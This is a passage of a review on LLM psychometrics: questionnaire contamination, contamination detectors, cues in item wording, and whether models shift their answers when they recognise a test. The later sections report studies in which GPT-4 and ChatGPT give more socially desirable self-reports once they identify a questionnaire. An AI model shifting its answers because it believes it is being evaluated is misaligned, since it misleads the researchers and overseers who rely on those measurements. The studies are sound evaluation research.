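For the PVQ-40, the instrument that matters most for measuring values, the highest recitation score was GPT-5's 2.77, which is surprisingly low given the conclusion of strong contamination. But GPT-5 supplied 88% of the PVQ-40's missing words and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 82%, so both may know the portraits better than their recitation scores suggest.

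The numbering could be one reason, because the PVQ exists in several lengths and the same portrait can have a different number in each. A model that correctly recited a portrait from the 21-item version would get a low score if the 40-item version has another portrait in that position. More generally, the task requires a model to remember an item's position as well as its wording, and a model could know all 40 portraits without knowing their order.

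The similarity figures give no clear sign that the average model recalled the items. The items it reproduced were about as similar to the originals as the construct definitions were (0.31 against 0.32), and on the PVQ-40 and the MFQ the definitions were more similar.

This comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The baseline is hard to beat because the researchers picked the right definition for each item, while the model was given only a number and had to supply the matching construct itself. But a model can also raise its similarity score by imitating the style of a questionnaire. Every PVQ-40 portrait describes what matters to somebody, so an invented one will resemble a real one to some extent. A more informative baseline would be the similarity between each real item and a plausible item invented for the same instrument.

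Refusals make some of the figures unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similarity score of 0.95 on the MFQ, by far the highest for any model and instrument, but it refused 96.9% of the 96 requests, so the score is based on about three answers. GPT-4o's MFQ score is based on a single answer.

A refusal also isn't evidence that a model wasn't trained on the item or can't recall it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 98% of the requests to recite the BFI or the PVQ-40, yet it was second only to GPT-5 at filling in words missing from their items. Developers train some models not to reproduce copyrighted text, so these models may refuse to recite a questionnaire they have memorized.

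The wording of a recall prompt can make a similar difference. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), researchers asked models for published survey results and allowed them to answer "unknown". The models declined in all 180 attempts. Without that option, two models gave estimates, and these were somewhat closer to the published figures than their answers to a neutral prompt. The researchers concluded only that their test had not led the models to reproduce the tables exactly, and that the models could still have learned the results approximately.

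### Why good scoring does not show memory

The study's best averages come from tasks that show the model the item. Han and colleagues interpret these results as familiarity with the instruments' scoring procedures, and call two of the tasks "evaluation memorization". But a careful reader can work out an item's construct, and usually its scoring direction, without having seen the instrument. Even much simpler programs that only compare texts for similarity can match items to constructs.

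Qwen3-14B did these tasks almost perfectly with little sign of remembering the items. Its reproductions of BFI items had a similarity of 0.28, below the definition baseline, and it supplied only 21% of the missing words. Yet it matched items to constructs with an F1 of 0.98, made no errors in scoring the options, and missed target scores by an average of 0.03 points. On the PVQ-40, its reproductions had a similarity of 0.19, far below the definition baseline of 0.41, but it made no errors in option scoring or target scores.

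GPT-4o supplied 58% of the PVQ-40's missing words, compared with 49% for Qwen3-14B, but missed the target scores by an average of 0.86 points. If hitting a target depended mainly on remembering the questionnaire, GPT-4o should have done better. The task may depend more on how well a model follows multi-step instructions.

Random guessing is also too low a bar for the scoring tasks. Of the BFI's 44 items, 16 are reverse-keyed. A model that ignored this and gave 1 to 5 points for increasing agreement with every item would score the other 28 correctly. On each reverse-keyed item, it would be off by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points across the five response options, or 2.4 on average. Its overall error would be 16 × 2.4 / 44 = 0.87, far better than the random baseline of 1.60, even though it ignored the only difficult part of the key.

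Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite very likely made this mistake, since its error was exactly 0.87 in all three runs. Its target-score error on the BFI, 1.04, is also close to the 0.97 that the mistake would produce. On the PVQ-40, which has no reverse-keyed items, the model scored every option correctly.

Missing knowledge can't explain some errors. Llama 3.1 405B had an option-scoring error of 2.25 on the BFI, worse than the error of about 1.60 expected from random guessing. This suggests that it misread the format or often reversed the scores when it shouldn't have.

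The missing-word task is better evidence because the prompt doesn't contain the answer, but it lacks a set of comparable items that were not in any model's training data. If a model supplied 57% of the missing words in the PVQ-40 and 50% in newly written portraits of the same length and style, memory would account for about 7 percentage points and good guessing for the rest. If it supplied only 15% in the new portraits, that would be strong evidence of memory. Han and colleagues did not run this comparison, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for the average model.

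The researchers also did not compare the value profiles of models that remembered many items with those of models that remembered few. Their results therefore establish contamination for some models, most clearly GPT-5, but do not establish that familiarity with the items affects the values a model reports.

### A famous test picture

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, tested whether language models remember a different kind of psychological test. In a *projective test*, a psychologist shows someone an ambiguous picture or inkblot and interprets what the person says about it. In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which dates from the 1930s, the person makes up a story about each of a series of numbered picture cards.

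Wang and colleagues designed a probe with three levels for models that can process images:

| Level | Example question | Strong evidence of exposure | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Is this picture from a famous psychology test? | The model names the test and the card | It gives only a general description |
| Standard interpretation | What is the story behind this picture? | The story closely follows the card's classic interpretation | The stories vary and have no clear link to it |
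| Background knowledge | When did someone create this image, and what does it assess? | The model knows the date, purpose or series | It makes guesses based on what is visible |

This design has an advantage over Han and colleagues' scoring tasks, because a card's number and date are arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from the scene. A model that names the right card has almost certainly already learned about it. Giving the standard interpretation is weaker evidence, because many people who had never heard of the TAT would think of ageing if they saw a picture of an old woman standing behind a young one.

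The researchers report results for one model, Gemini, on one card. They found strong evidence at all three levels. In the answer they quote, Gemini identified the picture as Card 12F of the TAT and listed common themes in people's responses, including conflict between generations and the approach of death.

But that answer also mentions GenPT, the researchers' new method, by name. Gemini is unlikely to have connected an old picture card with an unpublished project unless the chat already contained information about the project, perhaps from earlier conversations. If it did, Gemini may have had hints that the picture came from a psychological test. These would not necessarily reveal the card's number, so the identification is still some evidence of recall.

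Wang and colleagues concluded that current models had most likely trained on the classic pictures, so they created new ones for their own test. The new pictures were a sensible precaution, but testing one card on one model can't show how common the problem is. They could have strengthened the result by asking the same questions about the new pictures, to measure how often a model labels a picture as familiar when it can't have been in its training data.

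### Newer models

The newest models Han and colleagues tested date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated their five tasks on models released in 2026. The closest recent work on questionnaires is *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models' recall of Lithuanian items. The highest recall rate was only 4.7%.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it remembered each of 180 published papers, and what effect size each had reported for its main claim. The model said it remembered 14, but none of the effect sizes it gave for these was within 0.20 of the correct value, a generous margin for this measure. A model may thus recognise a paper, or say it does, without being able to reproduce its numbers, and the same could be true of a paper that reports questionnaire norms.

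*KMMMU* (2026), a test built from Korean exam questions with images, gave three leading models the first 35% of a question and asked them to continue it. The models seldom reproduced the rest faithfully. Gemini 3 Flash tried more often than the others and came somewhat closer to the originals. Some trials also named the exam and its year. This was expected to help a model that had memorised the question, but it brought no clear improvement.

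This method would be hard to apply to values questionnaires. The researchers used only questions longer than 150 tokens, because shorter ones often begin with generic instructions and leave too little specific text to reconstruct. A PVQ-40 portrait is far shorter than 150 tokens, and a BFI item is only a few words long.

### What general contamination detectors can show

Computer scientists have also developed statistical methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given dataset. Most of these methods look for small differences in how the model processes text it was trained on and other text, such as the probability it assigns to each word, without requiring it to recite anything.

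Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three such methods on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. They judged 201 of 335 results (60%) correct, and each method failed in a different way.

*LLM Dataset Inference* compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model has never seen. It worked well when the two sets were closely matched. But it wrongly indicated that the OLMo 2 models had trained on parts of the MMLU and DROP tests. The researchers think the method may have detected differences in difficulty or style between the two sets of questions. Newly written portraits that differ slightly in style from the published PVQ-40 could cause the same error.

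*Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* avoids the need for unseen texts by training a small model to write artificial ones. With 2,000 documents per dataset, the artificial texts were so easy to tell from the real ones that only 12 of 32 results were correct. With much more data, 23 of 32 were correct. A 40-item questionnaire has far too little text for this method.

*CoDeC* places another example from the same dataset before each text and checks whether this lowers the model's confidence in its predictions. The extra example usually raises confidence on a dataset the model hasn't seen, but often fails to raise it, and can even lower it, on one the model has memorised. CoDeC gave useful rough comparisons between models, but could not reliably tell which part of a dataset a model had trained on. The implementation that Zarzecki and colleagues used also ignores the first nine tokens of every text, which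 would leave little or nothing of a typical BFI item.

These methods need access to a model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models. Detection is even harder with only the model's written answers. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared several methods that work this way on several models and found that none did noticeably better than chance at telling training documents from others.

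How many items would a reliable test need? Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for a test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting contamination:

smallest detectable share of seen items ≈ 2.49 / (separation × √number of items)

Separation is the difference between a detector's average score on seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. If a model has seen all 40 items of the PVQ-40, the share of seen items is 1, and the detector needs a separation of at least 2.49 / √40 = 0.39. If the model has seen half of them, the detector needs at least 0.79.

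To see what separations are realistic, the researchers continued training a small model on 200 reading-comprehension questions, with four copies of each. Exact copies produced a separation of about 1.0, paraphrases 0.7 and scrambled versions 0.4. Detecting a whole questionnaire therefore looks feasible. But when the model saw only the answers or the reasoning behind them, the researchers detected no separation. A paper that reports how people rated the PVQ-40 without reprinting the portraits might also go undetected, even though a model could learn from it which ratings are typical.

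The formula also underestimates how many items are needed when tests are small. In all nine settings that passed the researchers' validity checks, the number it gave was too low to reach the intended 80%. Estimating the separation also requires matched items that the model is known to have seen or not seen, which outsiders generally can't obtain for a commercial model. Shihab and colleagues also developed a stricter method that guarantees a minimum for the share of items a model has seen. To certify a share of 10% to 20%, it would need between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each comparison group.

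A negative result from any of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a questionnaire was absent from the training data. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, recommend reporting "no contamination detected" as the result of one method used with a particular level of access to the model. Searching the training data directly is more reliable, but possible only when developers make the data available.

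## Recognising what an item measures from its wording

The BFI's agreeableness scale includes the item "has a forgiving nature". Even a reader who has never seen the inventory can tell from the word "forgiving" what the item measures, so recognising the construct does not require memory of the questionnaire. The models that Han and colleagues tested were much better at recognising constructs than at supplying missing words.

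Psychologists studied how easily people recognise constructs long before language models existed. In *Construct-irrelevant item attributes*, Widhiarso, Steyer and Perossa (2025) call an item obvious if most respondents can see what it measures, and subtle if they can't. "I am conscientious" is very obvious. "I enjoy detective stories", from the MMPI, a clinical personality test, is subtle because it looks like a question about hobbies. Test developers use subtle items mainly to make faking harder.

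Subtle items, whose wording doesn't make clear what they measure, are harder to fake than obvious ones, but people can still fake them. Vidotto, Anselmi and colleagues (2018), in *Using Overt and Covert Items in Self-Report Personality Tests*, gave 267 students a 27-item test of alexithymia, which is difficulty in recognising and expressing emotions. Psychotherapists had judged 21 of the items obvious and 6 subtle. All the students imagined applying for an attractive job, but only half were told that the employer wanted someone emotionally detached and that they should answer accordingly. These students scored 1.46 standard deviations higher than the others on the obvious items and 0.47 higher on the subtle ones.

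Recognising what a question measures doesn't always make the score less useful. *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, a paper on faking, gives the example of a job interview question about a conflict with a coworker, which might target agreeableness. According to research reviewed in *The Effect of a Dilemma*, candidates who work out what such questions measure get higher interview scores and also do better in the job. Perhaps someone who notices that a question is about cooperation also notices when colleagues need help. Recognition would be similarly harmless in a language model if the model behaved the way its answers suggest.

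### Can models name the construct?

In 2026, researchers tested construct recognition in seven openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families. They showed each model one item and the definition of one construct, and asked whether the item measured that construct, yes or no. They repeated this for every pairing, so each model judged "has a forgiving nature" five times, once for each Big Five trait.

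The models' average F1 was 0.83 on the BFI-44 and 0.80 on a ten-item version. It was 0.69 on the PVQ-40 and 0.72 on the 21-item version. A model that always said yes would score about 0.33 on the BFI-44 and 0.18 on the PVQ-40.

The models may have understood the portraits despite the lower PVQ figures, because neighbouring values overlap and a model loses points whenever it accepts a portrait that officially belongs to a neighbour. If it accepts all three power portraits as measuring power, but also six others, its precision is 3/9 and its F1 is 0.50. Power was one of the hardest values for the models, along with security and tradition.

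The team ran the same test on Value Portrait, a set of realistic scenarios. It contains 104 messages, such as letters to an advice column and requests to chatbots, with five possible replies to each. Its developers had asked 681 people how similar the replies were to their own thinking. They linked a reply to benevolence, for example, if people with higher benevolence scores tended to rate it as more similar. The models' average F1 was 0.09, which is close to chance.

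That contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The scenario prompt asked whether the text *primarily* measured a construct, which is a stricter question than the one about questionnaire items, even though a reply could be labelled with several constructs. The labels also came from correlations in people's ratings, not from judgements of what a reply was about. A psychologist might do badly at predicting them too, and the researchers had no data on how well people recognise the constructs. Still, it is safe to conclude that the constructs are much easier to recognise in the questionnaires than in ordinary conversation.

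### What the wording gives away

The models might have done well because they remembered which scale each item belongs to. To find out how much the wording alone reveals, the researchers used a sentence encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They encoded every item and every construct's definition, then assigned each item to the construct with the most similar definition.

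The encoder matched 31 of the 40 PVQ-40 portraits to the right value and 34 of the 44 BFI items to the right trait. Its accuracy across the four questionnaires was 77–81%, compared with about 10% for values and 20% for traits by guessing. On the replies in the realistic scenarios, its accuracy was only 11% for values and 26% for traits. With four other encoders, the cues were also much stronger in the questionnaires than in the scenarios.

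The encoder had no scoring key and no information about which questionnaire an item came from, so it could only compare meanings. If that is enough to sort most of the items, a language model could sort them correctly without having memorised anything about the questionnaire.

Encoders also learn from large collections of text, which could include the questionnaires, but the approach predates modern language models. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, used older text-analysis programs to measure how similar the items of several workplace surveys were in meaning. These similarities explained 60–86% of the variance in the patterns of real people's answers. *semanticfa* (2026), a paper about software for this kind of analysis, notes that Hommel and Arslan took an encoder trained to predict correlations between items and tested it on newly written items.

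Wording also reveals how values relate to one another. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) encoded the 57 items of a revised Portrait Values Questionnaire as embeddings. At first, the embeddings were too similar, even for items measuring opposing values, because the portraits share so much of their style. The researchers therefore subtracted the average embedding from each one, which left mainly the differences in content. The similarities between values then explained 55% of the variance in the corresponding human data from 49 countries.

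A model's answers can therefore fit Schwartz's circle of values even if the model has never read about Schwartz. This weakens one reason to suspect contamination in the GPT-3 profile that Miotto and colleagues found.

### How to measure consistency

When a model rates all the benevolence portraits high and all the power portraits low, it appears to have stable values. The researchers measured this kind of consistency with *eta-squared*, the share of the variation in item scores that the constructs explain:

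eta-squared = variation between constructs / total variation

Suppose two models each rate two power items and two benevolence items, and both use the ratings 1, 2, 5 and 6 once.

| | Power items | Benevolence items | Eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 0.94 |
| Model B | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 0.06 |

The average rating is 3.5 for both models. The squared distances of the four ratings from 3.5 are 6.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 6.25, which add up to a total variation of 17. To get the variation between constructs, one replaces each rating with the average for its construct. Model A's averages are 1.5 and 5.5, each 2 points from 3.5, so the variation between constructs is 4 × 2² = 16, and eta-squared is 16/17 = 0.94. Model B's averages are 3 and 4, each half a point from 3.5, so the variation between constructs is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and eta-squared is 1/17 = 0.06.

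Some of this consistency arises by chance, especially when each construct has few items. Assigning the items to constructs at random would give an average eta-squared of 0.23 on the PVQ-40 and 0.09 on the BFI-44. The eight models in the team's main experiment averaged 0.526 on the PVQ-40 and 0.492 on the BFI-44. One of them, Qwen3-235B, gave every power portrait the lowest possible rating and every benevolence portrait the highest.

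Such a pattern could come from a stable disposition, or from a model that recognises "power" and "benevolence" and has learned which one a good assistant should prefer. The team found that the models' questionnaire profiles diverged from the probabilities they gave to replies in the realistic scenarios, which supports the second explanation.

### Hiding the construct

To test the role of cues directly, the researchers rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and the BFI-44. They tried to make it less obvious what each item measures without changing what it measures, its answer options or its scoring direction, including for the 16 reverse-keyed BFI items. Most rewrites replaced a general description with a concrete example. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". "Has a forgiving nature" became an item about meeting a friend for coffee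 a week after that friend let one down badly. The portrait of someone who wants to be rich now describes a person who cares that their bank balance keeps growing.

An item with no trace of its construct would no longer measure it, so the team aimed only to weaken the cues. They checked the new items with the encoder and with the yes-or-no recognition test, this time on all eight models, and then had the same models answer the items.

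| | BFI-44 original | BFI-44 rewritten | PVQ-40 original | PVQ-40 rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the encoder placed correctly | 34 of 44 | 21 of 44 | 31 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Models' recognition (F1) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Eta-squared | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.526 | 0.432 |
| Eta-squared expected by chance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

On the BFI-44, eta-squared fell in all eight models, and its average halved. After subtracting the level expected by chance, consistency fell by about 63%. The p-value of 0.004 is how often a drop this large would occur if each model's change were equally likely to be up or down. This is the lowest value the test can give with eight models, because there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of ups and downs, and 1/256 is about 0.004.

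The result was weaker for the PVQ-40 than for the BFI. Eta-squared fell in five models and rose in three (p = 0.078), and consistency above chance fell by about 32%. The researchers called the evidence that cues matter suggestive for the PVQ-40 and strong for the BFI.

The checks may explain part of the difference. The rewriting hid what the items measure from the encoder on both questionnaires, but the models' own recognition of the PVQ-40's values fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. Some of the new portraits still make the value easy to identify. The one for religious tradition, for instance, describes a person who attends weekly services and prays before big decisions. If the models could still recognise most of the values, consistency should drop only slightly even if recognition is its main cause.

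### Before and after instruction tuning

If models answer consistently because they recognise a value and know how an assistant should feel about it, instruction tuning should strengthen the pattern. The team tested this with four pairs of models. Each pair was a base model, which had only been pretrained, and the assistant its developers made from it.

Base models often don't answer questionnaires properly, so the researchers numbered the answer options and used the probability that each model assigned to each number. They did this for both base models and assistants, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the previous table.

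| Average eta-squared | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40, original | 0.417 | 0.613 |
| PVQ-40, rewritten | 0.453 | 0.447 |
| BFI-44, original | 0.379 | 0.361 |
| BFI-44, rewritten | 0.192 | 0.163 |

Instruction tuning increased consistency on the original PVQ-40 in all four pairs, but average consistency hardly changed on the rewritten version. The effect was smaller for the rewritten items in every pair, which gives a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with four pairs.

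The questionnaire scores also moved in the direction one would expect of an assistant. In the model pairs, 11 of the 12 scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose after instruction tuning, and the average change across all 12 was a rise of 0.88 points. In the realistic scenarios, seven of the corresponding scores rose and five fell. Instruction tuning thus seems to teach models to endorse kindness when questionnaire items are openly about it, without a matching change in the replies they favour.

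On the BFI-44, however, instruction tuning had no consistent effect on eta-squared, and rewriting the items reduced consistency in all four base models as well. Something other than a learned idea of how an assistant should answer must have made the base models more consistent on the original items.

### Familiar wording or obvious meaning?

Rewriting "Is talkative" removed both an obvious cue to extraversion and wording that appears verbatim on thousands of web pages. The drop in consistency could therefore mean that the models had relied on the cue, on their memory of the item, or on both.

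A third version of each item would help separate these explanations. For example, "Finds it easy to forgive people" keeps the cue in "has a forgiving nature" but changes the familiar phrase. The team did not include a version like this.

The base models offer some indirect evidence. A base model shares its pretraining with the assistant made from it, so if the PVQ-40 was in the pretraining data, both were exposed to it. On average, the base models were no more consistent on the original portraits than on the rewritten ones (0.417 against 0.453), so familiar wording alone doesn't seem to make a model consistent on the PVQ-40. But instruction tuning could make a model better at using memorized text, and the base models' drop on the BFI-44 is compatible with either explanation.

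Across the 37 models in *Plausible but Not Valid*, the share of Lithuanian items a model could recall had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how closely its answers resembled those of human respondents. This suggests that a model can give humanlike answers to a questionnaire without remembering its items. The evidence is limited, though, because 22 of the models recalled no items, and the study could not rule out that models had learned from the English versions.

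### Recognising the construct or the desirable answer?

On the BFI-44, models that were better at naming the constructs tended to be less consistent, the opposite of what we would expect if recognition made them consistent. Across the seven models with both figures, the correlation between recognition score and eta-squared, the measure of consistency, is about −0.7. GPT-OSS-120B had the best recognition score, 0.98, but its eta-squared of 0.146 was not clearly above chance. Gemma3-4B had the worst recognition score, 0.67, and the highest eta-squared, 0.787.

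Seven models are too few to establish that better recognition reduces consistency. But the result suggests that naming the construct an item measures when asked is different from using that knowledge to answer the item.

A model might answer consistently within each trait just by always choosing the more flattering answer. Suppose this gave it a score of 5 on every agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness item and 1 on every neuroticism item. Its scores would be identical within each trait, so its eta-squared would be 1, even though it would not have needed to distinguish agreeableness from conscientiousness. Many of the rewritten BFI items replace a flattering or unflattering adjective with a plain description of behaviour, which would make this strategy harder.

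Desirability does affect models' answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. To interpret this dimension, they had people rate 289 of the items. Models at one end were more inclined to agree with items about feelings and other inner experiences, while models at the other end were more inclined to agree with socially desirable items. Six rated properties, including these two, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension.

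Those findings suggest that the rewriting may have had another side effect. "Worries a lot" became an item about lying awake over tomorrow's appointments, and "tends to be lazy" became one about putting off the laundry. A chatbot might say it worries about making mistakes but reject the new item because it doesn't sleep. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends the opposite, removing references to bodies and personal histories when adapting a human questionnaire for a model. If the new items added details that a model can't sensibly apply to itself, its answers could become less consistent even if cues had played no part.

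### Do the rewritten items still measure the same thing?

The simplest alternative explanation is that the rewritten items are worse. "Remains calm in tense situations" became "was the one giving directions when the fire alarm went off". Plenty of calm people have never been in that position, and some who have may have given directions only because they were the fire warden. A set of items this narrow could produce scattered answers from people as well as language models.

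The PVQ-40 poses a further problem because it measures values, which are goals. The original portrait of someone who wants things to be organised and clean says that this is important to the person. The rewritten portrait describes labelled kitchen jars and shirts that all face the same way in the closet, so it comes closer to measuring a habit than a value.

After the rewriting, the models' questionnaire profiles agreed more closely with their profiles from the realistic scenarios. The average correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for the PVQ-40 and from 0.26 to 0.46 for the BFI-44. This is evidence that the new items are not merely worse, because adding only noise should have lowered agreement with a separate measure. But each correlation compares just ten values or five traits, so the averages from eight models are not very precise.

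A test on people would be much more convincing. The researchers report checks with the encoder and language models, but no data from people who answered the rewritten items. The 681 participants had rated replies to the scenarios, not the new questionnaire.

Research on subtle items doesn't settle what such a test would find. Widhiarso and colleagues report mixed results, including evidence that subtle items are worse at distinguishing people with more of a trait from people with less. But in the alexithymia experiment, Vidotto and colleagues estimated that a scale of 21 subtle items would be about as internally consistent as the 21 obvious ones.

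Human data would also give a standard for judging the models' consistency, because people's answers depend on wording too. *What are we really measuring?*, a review of this research, argues that wording can shape a questionnaire's structure as much as the psychological constructs do. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* analysed 50 Big Five items with the same encoder the rewriting team used, and found a correlation of 0.53 between the structure of the items' meanings and that of people's scores.

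The most useful comparison would be to give the same people both versions of all 84 items. If eta-squared fell by half in people too, the BFI result would reflect the new items more than the language models. If people stayed consistent while the models did not, it would be much harder to attribute the models' original consistency to a stable disposition.

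## Recognising that a questionnaire is being given

A model can associate "has a forgiving nature" with agreeableness without identifying the phrase as part of a personality test. Test recognition means identifying that a test is being given, often from clues outside the item, such as a numbered list, a scale from 1 to 5, or an instruction to reply with a number only.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which examines models' written reasoning, scores the belief that a question comes from a test separately from the belief that the user is testing the model. If someone pasted a magazine's personality quiz into a chat out of curiosity, the model could recognise the quiz without thinking that anyone was testing it. Asking a model where some questions come from shows only whether it recognises the test, but the usual worry is that it changes its answers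 because it thinks someone is judging it.

### One question or twenty

The best-known experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is now partly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024, later published in PNAS Nexus), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, starting a new chat for each batch. A model therefore saw between one item and a fifth of the questionnaire at a time.

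Putting more questionnaire items in each prompt made GPT-4 describe itself more favourably. When the number of items rose from 1 to 20, its scores moved an average of about 0.8 points towards the socially desirable end of a five-point scale. Neuroticism, for instance, fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population.

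The researchers also tested whether models could identify the source of five randomly chosen items as a personality survey.

| Model | Shift from 1 to 10 items per prompt (human standard deviations) | Identified the survey from five items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.06 | Over 90% |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 | Over 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | Over 90% for "Claude 3" |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 45% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 | 55% |
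| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | Over 90% for "Claude 3" |

Salecha and colleagues suggest that the better a model recognised the survey, the more its answers shifted, but the relationship is loose. Claude 3 identified the survey about as well as GPT-4, yet both versions of it shifted much less than GPT-4, and Haiku shifted less than GPT-3.5.

### Did recognition cause the shift?

*Beyond BFI* (2025) showed that the BFI scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o changed substantially with the number of questions per prompt and with whether the prompt included the earlier dialogue. Varying the number of questions alone can't isolate the effect of recognising the questionnaire, because a model that sees several questions at once may also be keeping its answers consistent.

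When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, its answers became more desirable even if the prompt contained only one item. The effect was about as large as that of showing five items without an announcement. The single item left no other answers to be consistent with, so this result is the experiment's best evidence that recognising a test changes the answers. But the words "Big Five" could also lead a model to draw on what it has read about the five traits, including which scores people admire. Announcing a survey without naming it would help separate this effect from that of recognising a test.

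Recognising the survey may not explain the whole shift in GPT-4's answers. The model could already identify the survey over 90% of the time from five items, yet the shift grew from 1.06 standard deviations at ten items to 1.20 at twenty. GPT-4 may have become more certain that it was taking a test, or the extra items may have affected its answers in some other way.

GPT-4's single-item neuroticism score of 2.87 is close to 3, the middle of the scale. A model could get that score by choosing the neutral option for questions it could not interpret, so the single-item answers are not necessarily the honest ones.

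Alternatively, GPT-4 may have agreed with more statements when the prompt was longer. To test this, the researchers negated items so that all were reverse-keyed. The shift toward more desirable answers in larger batches fell by about half, from 0.81 to 0.38 points, but didn't disappear, so agreement can't be the full explanation.

In a version with no reverse-keyed items, the shift was 0.76 points. The shift was about as large in the original questionnaire, which mixes reverse-keyed and other items. If a tendency to agree explained the gap between 0.76 and 0.38, the original's shift should have fallen between the two. The negated wording may therefore have weakened the effect by itself, perhaps because a model processes "I don't worry" differently from "I worry".

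### What the paraphrase check shows

GPT-4 had probably seen the questionnaire in training, so Salecha and colleagues also tested it with handwritten paraphrases of the items and found "similar levels of bias". A model that depended on remembering the exact sentences should have shown less bias on the paraphrases, so recalling the items doesn't explain the result. GPT-4 could still have recognised that it was being given a test, because the paraphrases kept the meaning of the items and the questionnaire format.

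This does not show that the original and reworded items got the same scores. Suppose a model's extraversion score on the original items is 3.5 when they are given one at a time and 4.3 when they are given in batches of 20, while its scores on the paraphrases are 3.2 and 4.0. The shift is 0.8 for both versions, but the original items score 0.3 points higher at either batch size. Part of that difference could be a familiarity effect, which comparing the shifts would not reveal. The article's main text gives no scores for the two versions, so we can't tell from this check whether they differed.

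Contamination could also matter more broadly, because a model has to learn from its training data what a personality test is and which answers people admire. Salecha and colleagues expected similar shifts on other measures as popular as the Big Five, but thought the effect might not appear for constructs that are rarer in training data or less related to social approval.

### Health questionnaires

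*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) made a similar comparison with four questionnaires about anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. In April 2025, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 answered as "a random member of the public". Each prompt contained either one item or the whole questionnaire, and there were 100 completed trials for each combination of model, questionnaire and format.

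In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, showing all the items together made the answers significantly more desirable. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o's answers hardly changed and GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking with the full set.

The table gives the range of the models' average scores. Higher scores mean worse health on every questionnaire except the last.

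| Questionnaire | Items shown singly | Items shown together | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, out of 21) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | About 3 |
| Depression (PHQ-9, out of 27) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | About 3 |
| Alcohol use (AUDIT), o1 models | 11.7–13.1 | 7.2–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Alcohol use (AUDIT), GPT-4o models | 2.5–3.0 | 2.7–5.2 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (FANTASTIC, out of 100) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

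All 14 shifts towards more desirable answers also brought the models closer to the population average. The prompt asked the models to imitate an ordinary person, and few ordinary people have moderate to severe anxiety. Seeing the whole questionnaire may have helped the models follow the prompt, perhaps by leading them to draw on published norms. The norms come from particular samples, such as German adults for anxiety and depression, so O'Malley did not test the models' scores against them. Still, we can't tell from these results whether the models shifted to give a better impression or to imitate an ordinary person more accurately.

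O'Malley acknowledges that the design can't isolate the effect of recognition. A longer prompt might lead a model to write in a more clinical style, and a mixture of positive and negative items might push its answers towards the middle. O'Malley also assumed, without asking the models, that they could not recognise a questionnaire from one item. One proposed remedy is to hide the items among neutral questions in a prompt of the same length. Another is to keep the length fixed and vary only whether the prompt reveals the purpose.

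### When newer models recognise a test

Recognising a questionnaire does not always make a model's answers more flattering. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) addressed ChatGPT (using GPT-5-class models), Grok 4 and Gemini 3 as therapy clients and then gave them psychological questionnaires. When ChatGPT and Grok were given a complete questionnaire, they often identified it and gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. In extended-thinking mode, ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 for anxiety when given one item per turn and 0 when given all seven at once.

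Gemini often reported severe symptoms even after identifying the questionnaire. Its Pro version scored 15 for anxiety when given the items one at a time and 19 when given the full questionnaire. Researchers therefore can't assume which way a model's score will move when it recognises a test. These results are also a poor guide to ordinary testing because they come from a therapy setting, where Khadangi and colleagues found that the therapist's manner strongly affected the anxiety scores.

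### Political and values questionnaires

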